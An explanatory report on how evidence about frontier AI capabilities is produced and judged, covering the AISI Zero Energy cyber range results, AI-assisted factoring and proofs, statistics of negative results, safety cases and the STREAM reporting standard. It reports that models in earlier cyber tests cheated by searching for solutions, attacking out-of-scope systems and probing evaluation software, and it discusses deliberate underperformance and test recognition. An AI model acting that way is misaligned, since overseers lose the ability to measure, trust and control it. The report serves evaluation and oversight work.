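# Sharing Evidence of What Frontier AI Can Do with Regulators, Courts, the Public and Rivals

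## What is capability evidence, and who needs to check it?

Capability evidence is information that one party produces, and others rely on, about what an AI system can do. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer, the company that trains such a model and decides on its release, usually tests the model before release and publishes some of the results in a document called a system card. Third-party evaluators (government institutes, non-profit groups, security firms) run further tests, sometimes with access that ordinary users lack. Regulators, courts, the public and competing developers then have to act on the results. Most of them cannot run the tests or see the model, and few could judge the test methods even if they had that access.

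The basic unit of this evidence is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. A model may be able to break into a computer and still refuse nearly everyone who asks it to. So testers try to draw out the model's best performance with prompts, tools, computing time or further training, which is called elicitation. They may also switch off its safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, can do this because developers trust it as a testing partner. AISI says the aim is to elicit "a model's underlying capabilities".

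### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps and chose not to plant a way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, found no complete route to the target.

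Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which a model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login credentials. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password, which an attacker can often use in its place) of the administrator account in the company's research domain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed; an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and cost $168. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

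The test conditions matter as much as the score. The models' cyber safeguards were off. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had disabled a Windows feature that guards stored credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", which is roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold.

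### From transcript to decision

Each run leaves a transcript, the log of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and what came back. At 73 million tokens a run, the transcript is too long to read in full, so testers apply a rule that turns it into a score. The rule for Zero Energy is about as clear as such rules get, because a password hash is either right or wrong. But a model can reach the right answer in a way the testers never meant to reward. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI looked for cheating in earlier cyber tests of five models and found it in between 7.8 and 14.1 percent of runs, depending on the model. Some models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the evaluation software for answers. Asking the models afterwards did not help much, because they described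 their behavior as wrong in fewer than half of cases. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, so the models could not look up the answer. The router error, however, needed no cheating, and AISI's own review of the range had missed it.

The choice of scoring rule can also change the score. In April, AISI reported results on The Last Ones, an easier AISI range with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the range in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished, so it scores zero if only completed attacks count, even though it averaged 16 steps, half of the total.

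The next step is to infer an ability from the score. AISI claimed that the models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Most of those words are important to the claim, especially "simulated". Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this one network, but it is less exact than it looks. If the runs are independent, a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. More runs on this network would not show how the model would do on another. AISI had cautioned in May that "no single benchmark result" is a precise measure of capability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

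The claim could also be too weak. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model might have improved the results. It told readers to treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", a phrase that The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quoted. AISI also found in separate work that raising the cap on a model's computing budget changes its measured capability, and even how fast the frontier appears to move.

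Results can also be hard to compare because "hardened" has no single meaning. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI described its Zero Energy network as hardened, and GPT-6 Astra took control of it in every completed run. These findings need not conflict, since the two evaluators used different targets. Perhaps the router error or the disabled Windows feature made Zero Energy easier to attack than the word "hardened" suggests. Someone would have to compare the two set-ups to find out.

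Judging the risk from a model's abilities requires facts that are mostly not about the model, such as who can get access to it, which safeguards apply, and who is defending the target. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to the AISI result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model shipped with stricter protections. OpenAI reported that the first Astra model refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but more than one request in twelve was still not refused, and an attacker can try repeatedly.

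Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, set sensible limits on what the result shows. He wrote that it is not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and that it is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. That judgement rests as much on what the NCSC knows about British companies as on anything AISI measured, so a reader who wants to dispute it would first need to examine what the NCSC knows.

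A decision also needs a rule or a judgement about how much risk calls for what action. OpenAI's written rule, its Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company requires stronger protection. The top level is "Critical". A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy has little bearing on the "many real-world systems" clause because it is a single, simulated network. It fits the "novel attacks" clause much better, although the router error makes "end-to-end" debatable. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, so the choice of clause did not affect the outcome here, but it would for a model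 close to the threshold.

The NCSC advised organisations to patch flaws within hours, take unneeded systems off the internet and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh conceded that none of the measures were new. That makes the advice easy to defend, because a company that follows it loses little even if the AISI result overstates the danger. A decision to restrict a model's release would depend much more on the evidence.

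### What each audience would ask

To decide what to require, a regulator needs to know whether a determined attacker, using the version on public sale, could get through Zero Energy. Neither the AISI result nor OpenAI's refusal figure shows this, because AISI measured the models with safeguards off and OpenAI measured refusals. A regulator might reasonably ask for that test, on top of whatever the law already obliges a developer to report. It would also want to know how the tested version differs from the released one.

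A court usually examines past events. If attackers used GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company in late November 2026 and the company sued, the dispute would depend on what was true of the model at the time and who knew it. Before the first Astra model came out, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability. AISI tested the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, according to Diario TI. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17 and includes a change log, which could be important if OpenAI later revised a passage. The public learned of the AISI result on December 1, but a lawyer would want to know when AISI told OpenAI about it, and what the system card contained on the day of the attack. The NCSC's warning about old risk analyses came too late to count against the victim.

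The public has to decide whom to believe, and most people learn of a result from a headline. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* based its title on the fastest run, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much, as Engadget reported further down. Mathur's article is careful about the setup error, but it introduces Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network" with stronger controls. AISI had used the quoted words for The Last Ones, the easier range. These are ordinary slips when a technical finding passes through several hands in a day, but a reader who sees only the last version can't notice them.

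A rival developer wants to know whether its own model can do the same. The published numbers show that the task is feasible and roughly what budget it takes, but to test its own model the rival needs access to the range or needs AISI to run it for them. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. The question is pressing for makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found such models four to seven months behind closed ones on earlier cyber tests. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

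### Four grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is a bare assertion, where someone states that a model can or cannot do something and the listener has only the speaker's word. Even a precise number can be a bare assertion, as when a journalist quotes OpenAI's 91.5 percent figure without giving the requests it is based on or the rule for counting a refusal.

A documented report also gives the test conditions, so an outsider can at least find fault with the reasoning. In another cyber evaluation, AISI concluded that models had acted beyond their authorised scope, and it released some of the prompts. The security expert Bruce Schneier could then read the instructions and assess that conclusion, rather than simply accept or reject it. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), he agreed that the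 models had gone beyond the assignment, but noted that they "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions".

The level above documentation is a report that someone with access has checked by looking at the model, the transcripts or the test itself. The next level is a result that others can reproduce by rerunning the test. Reproducing the Zero Energy result would require the range and the Astra models with their safeguards off, which OpenAI gives only to those it trusts. Results on open-weight models are easier to reproduce, since anyone with the tasks can download the model.

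Each grade applies to a single claim, so one document can have two grades. OpenAI claims that its Astra models have reached the Critical level. AISI's work counts as a check of that claim by someone with access, and it supported the claim. AISI's own claim, that the models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, is a documented report. SpecterOps and the NCSC did valuable work on the design of the range, but that was not a check of the runs. The grades measure only how open a claim has been to correction, so a test that many laboratories can reproduce may still be a poor guide to risk.

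*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing. An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, as AISI did when it tested the Astra models on Zero Energy. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. Rerunning OpenAI's refusal tests to see whether the 91.5 percent figure was right would be verification. An audit is wider and more formal. The auditor, with access to non-public information, examines a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard and gives outsiders a conclusion they can rely on, at a stated level of assurance. AISI's test was not an audit of OpenAI because it did not cover how the company stores its models, who inside it may use them without safeguards, or how its managers decide on a release.

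Brundage and colleagues argue that published information will rarely be enough, even when it is honest. It seldom includes the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether the conclusions generalise, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the detail should stay confidential because it would help attackers. They therefore propose that auditors see the private material and publish their conclusions. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can mislead within weeks. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them fails.

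## Why is it easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot?

A tester can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to succeed once, but showing that it cannot requires ruling out every prompt, tool and budget that might have worked, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A developer that wants to release a model without extra protection often has to support this harder kind of claim, that the model lacks some dangerous ability.

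### Results that anyone can check

Some successes require almost no trust in the person reporting them. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on multiplying two large primes being easy and recovering them from the product being very hard. RSA Security once offered prizes for factoring particular products, and enthusiasts still work on the unsolved ones. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit prime factors of one of these products, which Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored "with Claude" on September 19, 2026. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the primes with a line of code. A reader can also check the last three digits by hand, since the primes end in 919 and 489, 919 × 489 is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

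A computer can also check a formal mathematical proof, even though it is much longer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of Lean's code, the kernel, checks that the logic has no gaps. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported on the day of release that the kernel had checked all 175,187 modules of the proof and rejected none. A second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

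Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had warned a week earlier that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. For example, the code may be flawless but prove something other than the advertised theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore covers four points: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves matches that statement, and the proof is valid.

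Proof checkers can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found a spate of them in 2026, and that some worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but built a new checker anyway. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

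A computer check lets people rely on a proof they cannot yet follow. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that he did not understand the proof yet but that the computer was "way pickier than I am". Most capability evidence is much weaker. The password hash in the Zero Energy test was also either right or wrong, but only someone with access to the range could check it.

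### What a success leaves open

A correct answer contains little information about how anyone found it. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* noted that confirming this took one division. Its explanation of how Lu found the number was a guess that Lu had tried primes at random. It also relayed a colleague's suggestion that the work took at least seven months, and reported that Lu had seemingly used no AI.

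Lu's technical account came out six days after the post. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), Lu used a well-known factoring algorithm on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, and Cognition's AI agents helped write and tune the code. The main computation took about two weeks, and the whole project used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. The 130 digits are equally consistent with both explanations.

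The same gap exists for RSA-896. Anyone can multiply the primes to confirm that Weis has the factors, but they must take Weis's word that Claude helped find them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which is equivalent to around 1,100 GPUs running continuously. The ability on display is therefore skilled programming help for someone who already has a lot of hardware.

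It also does not extend to the keys that people actually use. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, considers RSA-2048 still out of reach for ordinary computers. (Anthropic's lattice cryptography results have a similar limit, since, according to thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the main algorithm beats older methods only at key sizes far larger than real ones.)

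It is unclear how much the human contributed to the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that it did not do so earlier. The Lean code doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone or with a weaker mathematician, or how much the search cost.

One success also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. This hardly matters for a theorem, because one valid proof settles the question. It matters a lot to a company that wants to use the model every day. It matters less to an attacker, who can tolerate a low success rate if failed attempts take few resources and nobody notices them.

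A success can also be spurious, as when models in AISI's earlier cyber tests searched the web for solutions. RSA-896 and the Riemann hypothesis are good evidence partly because there was no published answer to find.

### Twenty failures

Suppose a model fails a task in all 20 test runs. If the runs are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)^20. Testers usually rule out a rate if it would produce a result like this less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.139, so the model could still plausibly succeed on about one in seven attempts.

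If a model's true success rate on a task is 5 percent, testers who run it 20 times have a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of seeing only failures and missing the ability. Someone who then tries 100 times has a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once.

More runs help, and they need not be prohibitively expensive. The last column of the table below assumes each run costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

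| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | $3,400 |
| 100 | 3% | $17,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $50,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $500,000 |

Twelve failures in twelve runs leave a true success rate as high as 22 percent plausible, just as GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes leave a rate as low as 78 percent plausible. The statistical uncertainty is the same, but one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, because that requires only a rate above zero. Showing that it cannot requires a rate of zero, or at least one too low to matter, and how low that is depends on how many people will try and how much damage one success would do.

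The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they may not be. If all 20 used the same faulty tool or unhelpful prompt, they could fail for the same reason, and together they may provide little more evidence than a single run. Three thousand failed runs with a broken tool would give a very small upper bound on the model's success rate, but that bound would not apply when the tool works.

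### What "the model cannot" assumes

Developers usually can't test a dangerous act directly, so they test the model on a safer or simpler proxy task. If the model fails the proxy, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions that inference depends on.

To show that a model cannot do something, testers must draw out its best performance, and they can fail to do so for mundane reasons. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of testers who wrongly conclude that a model cannot do a task because they did not use every enhancement available after training.

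Testers also run out of time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to test the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release, while a standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. If testers find a capability within four days, the evidence is as good as if they had taken 20, but finding nothing in that time is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than finding nothing in 20.

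How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think it may be defensible to assume that testers have found what attackers could, if the testers have more access than the public, such as a version of the model without safety training that they can train further. Attackers with ordinary access would then struggle to do better. This reasoning is much weaker for open-weight models, because attackers can do the further training themselves. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to show that testers had done so.

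The proxy must also be a necessary step toward the real harm. The misconfigured router, for example, offered a way around Zero Energy's outward-facing machines. If AISI had tested only whether models could break into those machines, reasonably assuming that an intruder has to start there, a model that failed would have looked harmless even if it could have used the router.

Even a sound negative result can go out of date while the model stays the same. Lu's factorisation used no new mathematics, but Lu estimates that better engineering cut the resources needed for the most demanding stage about tenfold. Better supporting software can similarly extend what an unchanged language model can do. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can test it again and tighten access, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

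Developers draw even stronger conclusions from negative results when they use them to forecast. They reason that if the current model lacks some early-warning ability, the next one won't suddenly have the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only if the warning ability appears first, and early enough for testers to catch it. They add that no method exists for predicting the gap between the two.

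All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. It might instead do badly on purpose, perhaps because a high score would bring restrictions, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. A model can't fake the factors of RSA-896, but it can easily fail to find them on purpose. If it holds back in one run, it may well do so in all of them, so running the test more times doesn't solve the problem.

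Researchers differ on how worried to be. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

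Both could be right, since a model can recognise a test without having any long-term plan. But these are informed judgements, and neither gives a regulator a numerical estimate of how much a capability score might understate what a model can do. Test recognition is probably a bigger problem for tests of what a model tends to do, because a model that behaves well only under observation will pass them. A model that recognises a capability test may still do its best.

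### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It splits one main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The main claim might be that releasing a certain model will not materially help anyone break into company networks. The smaller claims would be that the tests covered the main kinds of attack, that the testers had at least the tools attackers will have, that the model was not deliberately underperforming, and that the developer will test again when the tools improve. A reader can then see that 20 failed runs provide no evidence for any of these four claims, which is hard to see from a table of scores.

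Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, except where publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review both.

But a tidy structure can make a weak argument look strong. Each premise takes up one box in the diagram, whether it rests on 3,000 runs or on a hunch. Small doubts also compound. If four independent premises each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66 percent. And the developer, which wants to release the model, decides how to split up the main claim. Reviewers may not notice a premise that the developer left out, even if they check every premise listed. Barnett and Thiergart call even their own list incomplete.

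Writing the assumptions down still seems better than leaving them unstated, as long as someone has the power to reject the safety case. But it is hard to decide how certain the assumptions must be. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart would halt development unless the assumptions very probably hold, and they think nobody can yet justify several of them for autonomous systems. A regulator who applied that rule literally in 2024 might well have had to stop all frontier development. If that is too strict, regulators have to decide how much doubt to accept on grounds outside the safety case.

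Some developers can no longer argue that their models are safe to release because they lack dangerous skills. OpenAI, for example, rates its Astra models Critical in cybersecurity, so its case for releasing them has to rest on safeguards. But "nobody will get past the safeguards" is also a claim that something cannot happen, so it is hard to show for the same reason. If testers try 20 times to get past the safeguards and fail every time, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their success rate is still 14 percent.

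## What must a report say for an outsider to judge it?

Most people who rely on capability evidence see only a few paragraphs about each test in a system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what those paragraphs should contain, after taking comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their standard, STREAM, covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Its first version is for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

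STREAM has 28 items, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The information must be in the report itself, so human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper don't count. The score measures how well the test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of a bad test. Readers could then see that the test was bad.

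### The 28 items

Some rows of this table combine closely related items.

| Topic | What the report should state | Misreading this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Which ability the test measures, and what kind of attacker and attack it matters for | Treating general knowledge of biology as help with a weapon |
| | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the testers chose them before the test | Treating every low score as reassuring |
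| | A sample question and answer, and whether they are typical | Guessing the difficulty from the test's name |
| Test | The number of questions and, if the testers used only some, how they picked them | Assuming that a short or hand-picked test covers the subject |
| | The answer format, the scoring rule and any change to the designer's method | Comparing scores from two different versions of a test |
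| | Who wrote the answer key, and whether anyone checked it | Blaming the model for errors in the key |
| Human graders (3 items) | Their number and qualifications; their instructions and how they settled disputes; how far they agreed | Taking one grader's opinion for a measurement |
| AI grader (3 items) | Which model it is; its instructions; whether anyone compared its grades with a person's | Assuming that the grader is neutral, when some favor models from their own family |
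| Elicitation | The exact version tested, and how it differs from the released one | Applying an early version's score to the product |
| | Which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get round them | Mistaking a refusal for an inability |
| | Prompts, tools, computing budget and any further training | Mistaking weak effort by the testers for weakness in the model |
| Results | The average score, and the best one where a single success matters | Overlooking rare but dangerous answers |
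| | Error bars and the number of runs | Reading noise as a real difference |
| | Results under other test conditions, or a statement that there are none | Overlooking that the developer may have picked the most flattering set-up |
| Human comparison (3 items) | Who took part and how the testers recruited them; their scores, and how their test differed from the model's; their time, tools and incentives | Believing that a model "beats experts" who worked in another field, took a harder test or had no reason to try |
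| No human comparison (2 items) | The reason, and another reference point | Reading meaning into a bare percentage |
| Conclusions | The developer's view of the risk, and which evidence led to it | Assuming that every test counted equally |
| | What result would have changed that view, and whether the developer registered this in advance | Giving credit to a conclusion that would have survived any result |
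| | How much better the model may do as tools improve | Expecting the score to last |
| | How long staff had to weigh the results before release | Taking a rushed judgement for a careful one |
| | Any notable disagreement among the evaluators | Assuming that everyone agreed |

The item on answer formats matters because the format can change the conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025. OpenAI had given its o3 model a virology test as multiple choice with one correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in a harder format where they had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which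 came out after the system card. But a reader who relied on the two 59 percent scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

### How precise is 60 percent?

Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks, a score of 60 percent. The testers could have used many similar tasks, and a different 50 would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for this uncertainty. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which makes it 60 percent plus or minus about 14 points.

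Now suppose the 50 tasks are really ten groups of five near-copies, such as the same laboratory problem with different chemicals, and the model solves either all five tasks in a group or none. It has then solved six problems out of ten. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or 15.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 30 points above or below the measured 60 percent.

Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Miller's formula for clustered tasks increases the ordinary standard error to the extent that a model tends to pass or fail tasks in the same group together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

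A reader who knows only that the model solved 30 of 50 tasks can calculate the 14-point error bar, which treats the tasks as independent, but not the 30-point one, which accounts for groups of related tasks. Miller therefore recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. STREAM's checklist includes the number of questions and an error bar but doesn't mention groups, so a report could appear to satisfy both items and still give an error bar about half the proper size.

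The simple formula is unreliable on short tests, even with the right number of groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the formula's error bars were usually too narrow. With 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula fails most obviously when a model gets everything wrong, because the error bar is then zero, as if the model could never succeed. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which takes a few lines of code. For six successes in ten, it gives a range of 31 to 83 percent, so here the choice of formula matters much less than noticing the near-copies.

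Error bars also help readers compare models. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's industry department, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100. Their intervals overlap, so the second model may be no better. Checking for overlap is crude, though, and if both models answered the same questions, Miller advises comparing them question by question, which removes some of the luck in the choice of questions. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty in the difference falls from about 10 points to 7, still well above the four-point gap.

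These statistical methods are established and fairly simple, but *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for them, found that researchers still mostly report scores without error bars.

### What to compare a score with

A score of 60 percent means little until readers know what people or other models score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the scores were high enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. Their comparison is also flawed, as they disclose, because the experts took a harder format of the virology test than the model did.

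A careless human baseline can exaggerate or hide a model's danger. If the participants are in a hurry or have no incentive to try, they will score too low and the model will look too capable. A developer could avoid the expense of a human baseline by comparing its model only with other models, but then each release may look only slightly better than the last even as the models become dangerous.

The developer should also say in advance what score would count as crossing a capability threshold. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer registers, before testing, that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills. In the example, novices with a science degree score 60 percent on the same multiple-choice test, which is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores lower is unlikely to be much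 help in a laboratory. A higher score would only mean that more testing is needed. Without this commitment, the developer could see a score of 62 percent and then argue that the threshold should have been 65.

The commitment should also say how to treat the error bars. If the developer has to show that the model's true success rate is below 60 percent, then by the simple formula the model can solve at most 23 of 50 independent tasks, or 15 if the tasks are ten groups of near-copies. A developer that counts 29 out of 50 as a pass is using a much weaker rule, and readers should be able to tell which rule it chose.

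Comparisons are also misleading if the model has seen the questions before. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published tests and their answers. This contamination makes a score a poor guide to how the model will do on new problems. ISED suggests that evaluators keep some questions secret and report the score on those separately. If a model scores 80 percent on the public questions and 50 percent on equally hard secret ones, it has probably memorised some answers. ISED thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training material. The US standards agency NIST has started a program that tests models only on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

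Contamination normally raises scores, so it casts more doubt on a claim that a model can do something than on a claim that it can't. If a model fails a test even though the answers may have been in its training data, the failure is still informative.

### With and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should test a model with and without its safeguards. The results without safeguards approximate what could be done by an attacker who bypasses them, steals the model or trains away its refusals, while the other results show how the public version will respond when someone asks it for dangerous help.

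A report must give both a model's score on tests of a dangerous ability and how often it refuses dangerous requests, because an outsider can't judge from either alone whether the model is safe to release. A model that lacks the ability and refuses is probably safe to release, even with open weights. If it lacks the ability but doesn't refuse, the developer may still be able to release it, but needs better safeguards before the next model. A model that has the ability but refuses may be safe on the developer's own servers, as long as the developer can stop people from stealing it or getting around its safeguards. A model that has the ability and doesn't refuse should stay unreleased until the safeguards improve.

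Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with two OpenAI models that are now old, o1 and GPT-4o. Both answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of chemistry questions correctly, so they looked about equally capable. But GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests, and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. The sample was small, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way for GPT-4o, but the gap between the models was much larger. The capability scores are less solid because Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions innocuous enough that the released models rarely refused them.

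If a model can't do the dangerous thing, that is arguably enough for a safety case, and how often the model refuses has little bearing on whether it is safe now. Bowen and colleagues argue for measuring the refusal rate anyway, because it shows whether the safeguards will be ready when a later model does have the ability. That is a good reason for developers to run the test. For a model that already has the ability, the results on both ability and refusal are essential, and so is a test of how hard the safeguards are to get round, which Bowen and colleagues also recommend.

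The two results should come from the same or closely matched tasks, or readers can't combine them. AISI's Zero Energy result and OpenAI's refusal rate for the first Astra model come from different tasks, though they look like a matched pair. Testers should also check that removing the safeguards has not damaged the model. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

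### Rewriting a vague claim

Bowen and colleagues quote Meta's public account of its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Uplift is the improvement in what people can do when they have the model, compared with what they can do without it. The sentence leaves out who took part, what they tried to do, whether the model refused, and how large an uplift would have been meaningful. An outsider could check something more like this, in which all the details are invented:

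> In March 2026, 40 volunteers with no more than a first degree in science each spent eight hours planning a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Twenty had web search and a version of the model trained not to refuse, and they averaged 41 percent. The other 20 had only web search and averaged 38 percent. The difference is 3 points (95 percent confidence interval: −9 to 15). Before the study, we told AISI that we would treat an uplift of 10 points or more as meaningful.

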